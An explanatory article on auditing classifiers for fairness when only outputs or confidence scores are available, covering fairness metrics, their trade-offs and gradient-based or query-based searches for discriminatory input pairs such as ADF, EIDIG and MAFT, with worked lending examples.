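# Fairness auditing of models accessible only through outputs and confidence scores

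## What the auditor can see and which fairness questions it answers

A fairness audit tests whether a model treats people or groups differently on grounds such as sex, race or age, which researchers call protected attributes. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines a protected attribute as the identity trait that members of a social group share, and its examples include disability, religion and national origin. Banks, employers and online platforms use models to score loan applications, sort CVs and filter comments. Many people who want to check these models work outside the company that runs them and can only send the model an input and read what comes back.

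A consumer group might suspect that a bank's loan model turns down women too often. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, would call the group a third-party auditor, because it is neither part of the bank nor under contract to it. An external auditor, in their terms, is also independent, but the bank hires it, and the contract can set the scope of the audit. The consumer group can submit applications and collect the replies. A reply may be only "refused", or it may include a score such as 0.42, which lets the group investigate fairness questions that it couldn't with the decision alone. Which questions it can answer also depends on whether it knows which applicants are women and which would have repaid.

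### Three levels of access

With label-only access, the auditor sends inputs and sees only the final decision or, for a language model, the final text. Anyone who fills in an online loan form has this level of access. Score access adds a confidence score or a probability for the output. White-box access also includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and gradients (the rates at which its output changes as each input feature changes). The auditor can use the gradients to find which features to alter to push an applicant towards a different decision. An auditor with scores can approximate the gradients by changing one feature at a time slightly and comparing the scores. An auditor with only labels usually sees the same decision after each small change.

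Authors disagree about what to call the middle level. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reserve "black-box" for queries and outputs, and count sampling probabilities, from which a language model draws its next word, as "grey-box" access. Cen and Alur likewise file log probabilities under "gray-box". But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, call their testing method black-box although it cannot run without the network's output probabilities. Someone who reads that a black-box method works well may therefore be reading about a method that most outsiders cannot use. In what follows, black-box access means any query access without the internals. It covers both label-only and score access, and the text names the level wherever the difference matters. (How much access auditors ought to get is a separate dispute.)

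### The measures and the data behind them

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means a positive decision (the bank grants the loan), $S$ is the model's score, $Y=1$ means the true outcome is good (the applicant repays), and $G$ is the applicant's group, A or B.

The simplest comparison is the **demographic parity gap**, the difference between two groups' rates of receiving the positive decision:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

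The auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's group to compute the gap in selection rates. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio instead. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain the gap's limits in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A bank could accept creditworthy applicants from one group and uncreditworthy applicants from the other at the same rate, and the gap would be zero. But a model that predicted repayment perfectly would show a gap whenever the two groups repay at different rates.

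Hardt and colleagues propose **equal opportunity** instead, which compares only the people who would in fact repay:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

The auditor still needs only decisions from the model, but now also needs true outcomes, which in lending even the bank has trouble getting. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, attributes this to the selective labels problem, in which a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it granted the loan. The lender could grant some loans regardless of the prediction and see who repays, but such experiments raise ethical objections and decision makers rarely run them. The problem disappears where a model automates a human judgment, such as spotting harassment in online comments, because people can label the rejected cases as easily as the accepted ones.

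**Calibration within groups** concerns the scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that among the people in a group who receive score $s$, a fraction $s$ should turn out positive:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s \quad \text{for each group } g$$

If a credit model is calibrated for both women and men, about 70 per cent of those in each group who score 0.7 should repay. To check this, the auditor needs scores, outcomes and group membership. If calibration holds, knowing someone's group doesn't improve the forecast given by their score. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures departures from this condition as the average difference in outcomes between groups at the same score, with more weight on scores where both groups are well represented. Differences in opposite directions at high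 and low scores can cancel, making the average small.

A calibration gap between groups can also have more than one source. One group may have more members in a region where the model errs for everyone, or the model may err differently for otherwise similar members of the two groups. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) separates the two by sorting people into "pockets" whose features predict the outcome in similar ways, then comparing each group's average error within each pocket. The method needs each person's features and outcome but only predictions from the model, so it works on proprietary models.

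The **AUC gap** measures ranking. AUC stands for area under the (receiver operating characteristic) curve, but Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text*, give the more useful reading: it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means ordering by chance. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, compute it separately for each group and subtract:

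$$\Delta_{\text{AUC}} = \text{AUC}_A - \text{AUC}_B$$

This again takes scores, true labels and group membership.

A **discriminatory pair** involves two inputs and no population. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, inputs $x$ and $x'$ form such a pair if they agree on every unprotected attribute, differ on at least one protected attribute, and receive different decisions. The auditor can make up both applications, including the sex in each, so the test needs no true outcomes or records of real applicants. Label-only access is enough to confirm a pair, but finding one among millions of possible applications is much harder.

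| Measure | What the model must return | True outcomes | Group membership of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | Decisions | Not needed | Needed |
| Equal opportunity | Decisions | Needed | Needed |
| Calibration within groups | Scores | Needed | Needed |
| AUC gap | Scores | Needed | Needed |
| Discriminatory pair | Decisions | Not needed | The auditor sets it |

None of the measures in the table require weights or gradients. For most of them, an outside auditor with access to scores is limited much more by missing outcomes and group records than by limited access to the model.

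Nor can an auditor expect one model to do well on every row. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration within groups conflicts with another natural demand, that people who repay should receive the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who default. Let $p$ be the share of a group that repays, $y$ the average score of its repayers and $x$ that of its defaulters. Calibration forces the group's average score to equal $p$, so

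$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \quad \text{or} \quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, only one value of $p$ fits, so the groups must repay at the same rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $x=0$ and $y=1$. Roughly this conflict arose over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Critics showed that its errors fell unevenly on Black and white defendants, while defenders showed that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Equal AUC is easier to reconcile with calibration, but *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives an example of a model that achieves both and still produces an arguably unfair ranking.

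### Pair tests and group gaps

Hardt and colleagues call the group measures oblivious because these measures depend only on how predictions, outcomes and group membership occur together. They prove that two processes with different causes, which people might well judge differently, can have identical values on every such measure. In a pair test, the auditor gets around this limitation by changing the sex on the form, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the decision changes.

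Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, show how widely the answers to different fairness questions can differ. Their imaginary loan program lends to the 30 per cent of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30 per cent of purple applicants, so the demographic parity gap is zero. If savings are distributed the same way in both groups, the program refuses 70 per cent of the purple applicants who would get a loan if they were green with the same savings, and lends to 30 per cent of those who would not. The decision would therefore change for $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, or 42 per cent, of purple applicants if they were green.

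The reverse case, in which a program passes the pair test but lends to groups at different rates, is at least as common in practice. Galhotra and colleagues also describe a program that considers only income and savings. Changing only an applicant's age never changes its decision, so it passes the pair test on every input. Yet if older applicants have more money on average, it lends to a larger share of them. The pair test doesn't show whether that gap is unfair, because that is a question about lending policy.

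In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) give a more general definition of individual fairness, which requires a model to treat any two people similarly to the extent that they are similar for the task at hand. They also construct cases in which group rates match but individuals are treated blatantly unfairly. The discriminatory pair is the narrowest case of their definition, with two applicants who count as identical for the purposes of a loan. Applying the definition more widely requires an agreed measure of how similar two people are, which Dwork and colleagues concede is among the hardest parts of their framework to supply.

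Pair tests also have limitations. If the application form has no box for race, the auditor has to signal it another way, usually through a name. In a well-known 2004 experiment described in *Testing discrimination in practice*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks. Critics asked whether employers were reacting to race or to the social class that the names suggested. The experiment also held applicants' neighbourhoods fixed, which removed one of the ways race ordinarily affects hiring, so *Testing discrimination in practice* concludes that it probably understates the real disparity. The result of a pair test also depends on which inputs the auditor tries. Testing every possible application measures something different from testing those of the bank's actual customers, because a model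 may discriminate only on applications that no actual customer submits.

### Eight applicants and a threshold

Many models compute a score and then compare it with a threshold to reach a decision, which discards most of the information in the score. Suppose a bank lends to applicants who score above 0.5. Four applicants from group A score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and four from group B score 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.1. Two applicants in each group get a loan, so an auditor with label-only access reports a demographic parity gap of zero.

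If the bank raises the threshold to 0.7 without changing the model, two of the four people in group A still get a loan and nobody in group B does. An auditor who saw the scores could have computed this gap of 50 percentage points in advance, while one who saw only the labels would have had to wait for the new policy and repeat the audit. The gap can also reverse. At a threshold of 0.42, three people in group B get a loan and only two in group A do.

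Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that parity at one threshold need not hold at others. They propose *strong demographic parity*, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. They measure departures from it by averaging the absolute gap between the groups over all thresholds from 0 to 1. When the groups are the same size, this average can be computed by sorting each group's scores, pairing them in order, and averaging the absolute differences. Here that gives $(0.3 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.2)/4 = 0.2$, an average gap of 20 percentage points, although the labels showed no gap.

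Suppose the auditor also has true outcomes, and the applicants who would repay are those with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 in group A and 0.6 and 0.45 in group B. At the original threshold of 0.5, both creditworthy applicants in A get a loan but only one of the two in B does, so equal opportunity fails by 50 percentage points even though demographic parity holds exactly. The AUC is 1 in group A but 0.75 in group B, a gap of 0.25, because one of group B's four comparisons between a repayer and a defaulter is in the wrong order (0.45 against 0.55). Neither gap would appear in the bank's own records. The bank refused the applicant with 0.45 and never learned that she would have repaid. It sees repayment only from applicants it accepted, so the acceptance rate among known repayers is necessarily 100 per cent in both groups.

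A single summary statistic can mislead an auditor even when both scores and outcomes are available. If the repayers in group B were instead the applicants with scores of 0.6 and 0.55, both groups would have an AUC of 1 and the AUC gap would vanish. Yet at a threshold of 0.7, every creditworthy applicant in A would get a loan and none in B would. Borkan and colleagues, who worked on models that flag toxic comments, call this pattern a small score shift, in which the ordering within each group is perfect but one group's scores are lower. To detect it, they compare the scores of positives across groups, which in this example are the repayers. Without a shift, a repayer from A would outscore a repayer from B half the time. Here it happens every time, which is the most extreme value their measure can take.

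### What a confidence score is

If a model gives loan applicants a score of 0.6 for repayment, nothing guarantees that 60 of every 100 will repay. Scores that match observed frequencies are said to be *calibrated*, and auditors have to check whether they are. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of 2005 were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks, but found that their more accurate successors were not. The check requires only one confidence score and one correctness judgment per example. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain that language researchers outside the calibration subfield routinely introduce models and benchmarks without running it.

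For a language model, "confidence" can mean the probability that the model assigns to its next word or word piece, which an auditor sees only with score access. It can also mean the figure that the model writes when asked how sure it is, which an auditor can see even with label-only access because it is part of the text output. These written figures can be far from the model's actual accuracy. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 per cent confidence and was right about 82 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the test. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

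Uncalibrated scores affect some fairness measures more than others. Squaring all eight applicants' scores keeps them in the same order, so every AUC stays the same. If the bank also squares its threshold, from 0.5 to 0.25, its decisions do not change, and neither do the parity gap at that threshold or any discriminatory pairs. The parity gap averaged over all thresholds does change, from 0.20 to about 0.23. An auditor can therefore use uncalibrated scores to compare how a model ranks and classifies people, but cannot treat a difference of 0.3 between two scores as a difference of 30 percentage points in the chance of repayment.

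A score poses a harder fairness problem when it differs from the true frequencies by different amounts in different groups, as happens in real lending data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that risk scores computed without race or gender underestimated the likelihood of default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women, while men's scores were about right. These scores came from a model the researchers trained on the same proprietary features as the lender's, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that the lender's model errs in the same way.

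## Searching for unequal treatment with gradients

A discriminatory pair is easy to confirm but hard to find because there are so many possible inputs. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, report between 9.2 million and about 4 quadrillion possible inputs for each of the eight datasets they used. An auditor with white-box access can use the model's gradients to decide where to look. Since 2020, software engineering researchers have developed a series of search methods that do this. They have tested them mostly on small neural networks they trained themselves on public data about income, credit and bank customers.

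### Why random trial finds few pairs

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.5, and its model adds 0.04 to the score of every applicant who ticks "male". A woman who scores 0.2 would score 0.24 as a man, and the bank would refuse her either way. The decision changes only for women who score between 0.46 and 0.5. If women's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is 4 women in 100, even though every woman scores lower than she would as a man. Pairs of applicants who differ only in sex but get different decisions therefore lie along the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold.

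Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, measured how often randomly chosen inputs reveal unequal treatment. For a network that predicts from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000, the answer changed for about 3 in 100 random inputs when the researchers changed the sex. An auditor who wanted a single pair would therefore need about 30 attempts on average, which is manageable. But the researchers wanted thousands of varied examples that developers could use to retrain the network and make it fairer. Random trial is slow for that purpose, and it gets slower as the model becomes fairer.

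The gradient shortens the search because it predicts what a small change will do. If $F$ is the score, $g_a$ is the gradient's entry for feature $a$, and $\delta_a$ is a small change to that feature, then

$$F(x+\delta) \approx F(x) + \sum_a g_a\,\delta_a$$

A positive gradient entry for hours worked means more hours raise the score, and a negative entry for existing debts means more debts lower it. Someone who knows the signs can change every feature in the direction that helps and move an applicant from a score of 0.2 towards the boundary in a few steps. The idea comes from research on adversarial attacks, which use gradients to find small changes that make a network misclassify an image.

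### The two phases of ADF

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, turned this into a method called ADF, short for Adversarial Discrimination Finder. Its *global* phase looks for pairs in many different parts of the data:

1. ADF sorts the training records into clusters of similar people, usually four, and takes starting records ("seeds") from each cluster in turn.
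2. It makes every version of the seed $x$ that differs only in the protected attributes and submits them all to the model. If any version gets a different decision, ADF has a pair and goes on to the next seed.
3. Otherwise it keeps the version $x'$ whose score is furthest from the seed's.
4. It computes the gradient of the model's loss, the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to reduce, at both $x$ and $x'$. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected feature, ADF changes that feature by one unit in both records, in the direction that makes the model less sure of its current decision. It leaves the other features alone.
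5. It pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit, then returns to step 2, for at most ten rounds.

The third step matters because both records in a pair can cross the boundary together. If one round adds 0.1 to both scores, records at 0.42 and 0.46 move to 0.52 and 0.56, and both get the loan. Records at 0.36 and 0.46 move to 0.46 and 0.56, and only the second gets it. In experiments on toxic-comment classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found 22 per cent more discriminatory texts by following both members of a pair than by pushing one text towards the boundary with the same attack method.

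In a worked example from the census data, the seed is a man who works 40 hours a week and whose native country is missing from the record. Changing his sex does not change the prediction. After one round, he works 41 hours, three other coded features have moved by one, and his record lists a native country. Changing his sex now changes the prediction.

The *local* phase starts from each pair found in this way and collects as many neighbours as it can. Here the aim reverses: the two records already fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and ADF tries to keep them there. It therefore prefers to change features that hardly affect the score. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients at the two records, it picks feature $a$ with probability

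$$p_a = \frac{1/(|g_a|+|g'_a|)}{\sum_b 1/(|g_b|+|g'_b|)}$$

where the sum runs over the unprotected features. It moves the chosen feature up or down by one at random and checks whether the new pair still gets two different decisions. In the census example, hours worked has a probability of 0.61. ADF changes 41 hours back to 40 and records another discriminatory input. It makes up to 1,000 such attempts around each pair.

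The researchers tested ADF on six-layer networks trained on three tabular datasets: Census Income (32,561 training records), German Credit (600) and Bank Marketing (more than 45,000), which concerns whether a client will take out a term deposit. The credit network was 100 per cent accurate, probably because it had memorised its few records. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results, with the last column calculated from their counts.

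| Data and protected attribute | Share of random inputs that are discriminatory | Discriminatory inputs found by ADF | Share of ADF's distinct inputs that are discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 10.9% | 256,980 | 52% |
| Census, race | 9.8% | 139,179 | 40% |
| Census, sex | 3.1% | 47,644 | 18% |
| Bank, age | 4.6% | 364,758 | 52% |
| Credit, age | 27.9% | 233,664 | 59% |
| Credit, sex | 7.7% | 73,497 | 23% |

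ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, an earlier two-phase search that works without gradients, and took 59 to 107 seconds to find each thousand. The gradient clearly helps, but the last column somewhat overstates the benefit, because most of ADF's inputs come from the local phase, which searches only near discriminatory inputs it has already found. For sex in the census data, the global phase succeeded on 334 of 1,000 seeds, and each success led to an average of about 140 near-copies.

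### What EIDIG changed

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021) introduced EIDIG, which keeps both phases and makes them faster. Wang and colleagues, who built their own method on EIDIG, describe three changes.

EIDIG uses the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of the loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $J = -\log F_y$, where $F_y$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$, the two are closely related:

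$$\nabla J = -\frac{\nabla F_y}{F_y}$$

Since $F_y$ is positive, every entry changes sign but keeps its size relative to the others. A single step that reduces the model's confidence therefore goes in the same direction under either method, and EIDIG does not need to compute the loss.

EIDIG also uses *momentum* in the global phase, adding half of the total from earlier rounds to each new gradient so that the search keeps moving in a consistent direction and does not get stuck at a small bump in the score. In the local phase, each change is tiny and the gradient hardly moves, so EIDIG updates the feature probabilities only every few attempts (five in Wang and colleagues' settings).

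On average, EIDIG generated 19 per cent more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method and was slightly more than twice as fast. Retraining on its inputs reduced individual discrimination by 80 per cent, with a limited loss of accuracy. Later comparisons support the gain in speed better than the gain in the number of inputs. Across seven datasets, including medical and student records, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the number of discriminatory inputs generated by ADF and by EIDIG. In *NeuronFair*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that EIDIG generated more in all eight comparisons, but by margins ranging from 72 per cent for sex in the census data to 1 per cent for age in the credit data.

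### Neurons, bits and proxies

NeuronFair, a later method by Zheng and colleagues, takes its gradient from the middle of the network instead of the final output. It feeds in pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute and records how much each neuron, a unit that computes one number, responds to the difference. It then selects the most responsive neurons in the most responsive layer and searches for inputs that make them respond more. The path from the input to a middle layer is shorter than the path to the output, so the gradient is less likely to shrink to almost nothing. With sex as the protected attribute in the census data, NeuronFair found 122,370 discriminatory inputs, while EIDIG found 57,386. Their success rates were 28 and 27 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from trying more distinct inputs. Zheng and colleagues also applied the method to face detectors, altering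 the pixels of a photograph until a separate classifier assigned the person a different gender.

ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair treat every discriminatory input as equally bad. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, measure severity instead, with a method called DICE. Take one applicant and make all $n$ versions of the application that differ only in protected attributes. Sort the versions into groups that get roughly the same score, with $n_i$ versions in group $i$. One of their two measures of how much protected information the model uses is, in bits,

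$$\log_2 n - \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\log_2 n_i$$

With two sexes, two races and four age bands there are 16 versions. If all 16 get the same score, the result is $4-4=0$ bits. If each age band gets its own score, there are four groups of four and the result is $4-2=2$ bits. If every version gets a different score, the result is 4 bits. The search moves towards inputs with more bits, so it can make progress even where no decision changes. In 15 minutes on the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, DICE generated about 79,000 discriminatory inputs, compared with 21,600 for NeuronFair and 18,200 for ADF. In an hour's run over all the protected attributes, only six of the 230,593 test cases reached the maximum severity of 5.3 bits.

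The measure counts groups and ignores how far apart their scores are. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 contribute no more than scores of 0.6 and 0.7, although only the first pair would lead to different decisions at a threshold of 0.5. A developer who fixes the cases with the most bits first may therefore leave larger differences in treatment for later.

All of these methods need to change a protected attribute in the input, which is a problem when the loan form doesn't ask for sex. A method called fAux deals with this by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, then comparing its gradients with those of the model under test. If part-time work and certain occupations make the second model more likely to predict "woman" and the loan model more likely to refuse, the two sets of gradients point in opposite directions. That suggests the loan model is using those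 features as a stand-in for sex. It doesn't establish whether the use is unfair, because part-time work also affects income, and the result depends on how well the second model predicts sex.

### What a count of pairs measures

A confirmed pair proves that the model treats that one input unequally, because the two forms differ only in the protected attribute. It doesn't prove the same for other inputs, but if a developer has promised that sex never affects a decision, one pair that differs only in sex is enough to show that the promise is false.

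The totals in these papers are much weaker evidence about people. ADF found 256,980 discriminatory inputs for age in a dataset with 32,561 training records, so most of them cannot correspond to people in the data. The total also depends on the network and the time allowed. For sex in the census data, ADF found 47,644 discriminatory inputs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 33,365 in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, and about 18,200 in Monjezi and colleagues' 15-minute runs.

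The number of discriminatory inputs a search finds also depends heavily on how the auditor divides up the attempts. Quan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Global Search*, gave ADF a fixed total of 100,000 local attempts. It found 17,694 discriminatory inputs with 1,000 attempts around each of 100 starting pairs, and 27,525 with 200 attempts around each of 500.

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues on toxic comments allow a more direct check, because the researchers also recorded how many comments were discriminatory before the search altered them. One classifier changed its label for 117 of 1,000 comments that mentioned an ethnic group when the researchers swapped in another group, and the local search then generated 261,746 discriminatory texts. Another classifier changed its label for 51 of 1,000 comments that mentioned a religion, and the search generated 227,167. The second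 classifier's rate on real comments was less than half the first's, but its generated total was only 13 per cent lower. An auditor who wants to know how many people a model affects should take real inputs, change the protected attribute and count the decisions that change, as the researchers did before the search.

Finding few discriminatory inputs does not show that a model is fair. Quan and colleagues tested networks that developers had already repaired. In one case, NeuronFair took 3,324 seconds to find 148 discriminatory inputs. On models repaired by the same technique, Quan and colleagues' own search, which uses only confidence scores, found on average about 278,000 more than EIDIG did.

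The totals are useful for their original purpose, comparing search methods on the same network with the same budget. Using them as a measure of harm in an audit report would be a mistake.

### Applicants who could not exist

Many of the generated inputs describe implausible people. Methods such as ADF keep each feature within its permitted range, which rules out the 150-year-old that Zheng and colleagues mention as a possible search result. But this does not rule out impossible combinations of features, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

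The worked example from the census data shows how easily this happens. The man's native country was missing, which the data recorded as code 100. ADF reduced the code to 99, and because the list of countries stopped at 39, it gave him country 39. He was assigned a nationality because of how the data was numbered. A similar problem occurs with text. In one example from the same paper, the search replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies" as a near-synonym, which changed whom the comment was about.

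*Latent Imitator* (2023) objects that earlier searches, with or without gradients, do not guarantee that their inputs are legitimate or natural. Nasiri (2025), in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, likewise concludes that ADF, NeuronFair and DICE often fail to produce natural examples. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because a bank confronted with a discriminatory pair can reply that no such customer has ever applied, and the auditor may have no answer.

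Unrealistic inputs may still be useful for repairing a network. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their tabular networks on 5 per cent of the inputs that ADF had found, the share of random inputs that were discriminatory fell by 57 per cent on average. This shows that the networks depended less on protected attributes across the range of possible inputs. It doesn't show how much their decisions on real applicants improved, because random inputs are as artificial as the generated ones.

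*Latent Imitator* searches only among realistic inputs. It uses a generative model, a network that produces new records resembling real ones, and looks for unequally treated pairs among the records this network can produce. The search therefore depends on how well the generative model has learned the population, and it is most likely to miss rare but real applicants.

### Causal guidance and clusters of discrimination

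Du and Chen note that features change together. Older people are more likely to be married, for example, so changing only the age on an application from 25 to 60 may describe an unusual person. Their method, CausalFT, estimates from the training data which features influence which others. It then picks the unprotected feature that the protected attribute affects most strongly and lets the two members of a pair differ in both. The search changes only the remaining features, and where possible CausalFT matches generated inputs with real records from the test data.

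CausalFT works on top of an existing search method. It improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 combinations of dataset, model, search method and fairness measure, and found up to 420 additional discriminatory inputs. These figures measure how many problems the search reveals, not whether the inputs became more plausible. Letting two features change also means that a pair of inputs no longer proves which one the model used. If a 25-year-old single applicant and a 60-year-old married one get different decisions, the cause may be age, marital status or both. The distinction matters because a lender might defend the use of marital status where it could not defend the use of age.

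HyFair, the method in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), takes one set of unprotected features and tries every combination of protected attributes, as DICE does, but then counts the clearly different scores the model returns. The paper calls a model *k-discriminant* if it gives $k$ distinct outcomes for the same qualifications. An ordinary pair test compares only two outcomes. In one census benchmark with 90 combinations of protected attributes, HyFair found inputs with as many as 19 distinct outcomes. On average, fewer than 4 of the 2,245 discriminatory cases reached that maximum, so a developer can examine those few first.

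Unlike the gradient searches described here, HyFair can also guarantee that no discriminatory pair exists anywhere in the input space. It translates the network into equations and inequalities, then uses a solver to find a discriminatory pair or prove that none exists. A gradient search that finds none may have looked in the wrong places. The translation requires the network's weights and needs a lot of computation when the fairness question is complex, so HyFair uses the solver only for pairs and switches to randomised search to find larger clusters.

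The clusters don't show how many people are affected, but HyFair partly addresses this. It fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no conditions on the features, to describe where the severe discrimination occurs. Akash and colleagues use these conditions to repair the network, which reduced the number of discriminatory cases in the census benchmark from 2,245 to about 770. An auditor with access to the bank's records could count the customers who meet the same conditions.

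## The same search with confidence scores alone

Gradient searches such as ADF and EIDIG need the network's weights, which a bank is unlikely to give to a consumer group. Wang and colleagues designed MAFT (Model-Agnostic Fairness Testing) to run the same kind of search on gradients estimated from the model's scores, and it found about as many discriminatory inputs as the white-box methods did. They tested it on networks they had trained themselves, where queries are free. An outsider may have to pay for each query and may get scores rounded to two decimal places.

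### Searches before MAFT

Query-only searches are older than the gradient methods. In 2017, Galhotra and colleagues introduced THEMIS, which makes up inputs at random, changes the protected attributes and records how often the decision changes. If the share is $p$ after $r$ inputs, THEMIS stops once

$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}} < \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error the auditor will accept and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the decision changes for 3 inputs in 100 and the auditor wants to be within one percentage point, this takes about 1,120 inputs, or 2,240 queries for an attribute with two values. Label-only access is enough. The result is also an estimate of how common unequal treatment is across all possible inputs, which the total from a guided search can't provide.

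Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight decision programs, and 12 of the versions came from research on avoiding discrimination. Some programs designed to be fair still discriminated, in the worst case against 98 per cent of the inputs in one part of the input space.

Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, kept the random start but added a second phase. Their method, AEQUITAS, takes each discriminatory input it has found and changes one unprotected feature by one unit. Models usually give similar answers to similar inputs, so the neighbours of a discriminatory input are often discriminatory too. The most elaborate version tracks which features and directions have led to further discriminatory inputs and chooses those more often. On six classifiers, up to 70 per cent of the inputs it generated were discriminatory. But AEQUITAS learns a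 single set of preferences for all inputs, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas a gradient can point in a different direction for each record.

Symbolic Generation adapts its search to each record without using gradients. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, start with LIME, a tool that queries a model on many variations of one record and fits a simple model to the outputs. From this they build a decision tree, which might show that the bank refuses people with an income below 30,000 and more than two debts. Symbolic Generation reverses one of these conditions and solves for an input that satisfies the new set. It produced 3.72 times more successful test cases than THEMIS, but each LIME explanation uses queries before the method tests any new pair.

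### Estimating a gradient from scores

MAFT estimates the gradient's entry for feature $i$ with a difference quotient:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x)}{h}$$

Here $f$ is the score, $x$ is the record, $h$ is the size of the change, and $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a one in position $i$, so only feature $i$ changes. To see how accurate the estimate is, expand the score around $x$:

$$f(x+h\,e_i) = f(x) + h\,g_i + O(h^2)$$

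where $g_i$ is the true entry and $O(h^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $h^2$. Subtracting $f(x)$ and dividing by $h$ gives $\tilde g_i = g_i + O(h)$. The error is roughly proportional to $h$, so a step half as large gives about half the error.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.5, and a woman with $a$ years in her current job and $b$ existing debts gets the score

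$$f(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.4a-0.6b)}}$$

With three years and four debts, she scores 0.231. Another year would raise the score to 0.310, and another debt would lower it to 0.142. With $h=1$, the estimated gradient is $(0.079, -0.090)$, while the true gradient is $(0.071, -0.107)$. The estimate has the right signs, but its components are off by 10 and 16 per cent in size. With $h=0.01$, the estimate is $(0.0712, -0.1066)$, and the errors are about 100 times smaller.

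Suppose the model adds 0.3 to $0.4a-0.6b$ for men. A man with the same job history and debts scores 0.289, so the bank refuses him too. His estimated gradient has the same signs as the woman's, so the search gives both applicants another year in the job and takes away one debt. The woman now scores 0.450 and the man 0.525, so only he gets the loan. Estimating the two gradients took six queries, and checking the new pair took two more.

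MAFT otherwise follows EIDIG's two-phase search, using the estimate wherever EIDIG computes a gradient. The global phase uses only the signs of the estimate's entries and the local phase only their relative sizes, so a rough estimate is often good enough. A bad estimate wastes queries but can't produce a false finding, because MAFT counts a pair only after the audited model has given its two members different decisions.

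### How MAFT compared with white-box search

Wang and colleagues tested MAFT on seven public tabular datasets, covering income, credit, bank marketing, diabetes, heart disease, medical spending and student performance. The smallest had 297 records and the widest had 137 features. They paired each dataset with its protected attributes to make 14 benchmarks, and used six-layer networks for all of them. Each method could use up to 1,000 seeds in the global phase and make 1,000 attempts around each discriminatory input it found there. The table shows MAFT's average results.

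| MAFT compared with | Access the other method needs | Discriminatory inputs found | Inputs found per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIDIG | White-box | 5.58% more | 15.91% fewer |
| ADF | White-box | 7.92% more | 70.77% more |
| AEQUITAS | Label-only | 1,369% more | 28% fewer |

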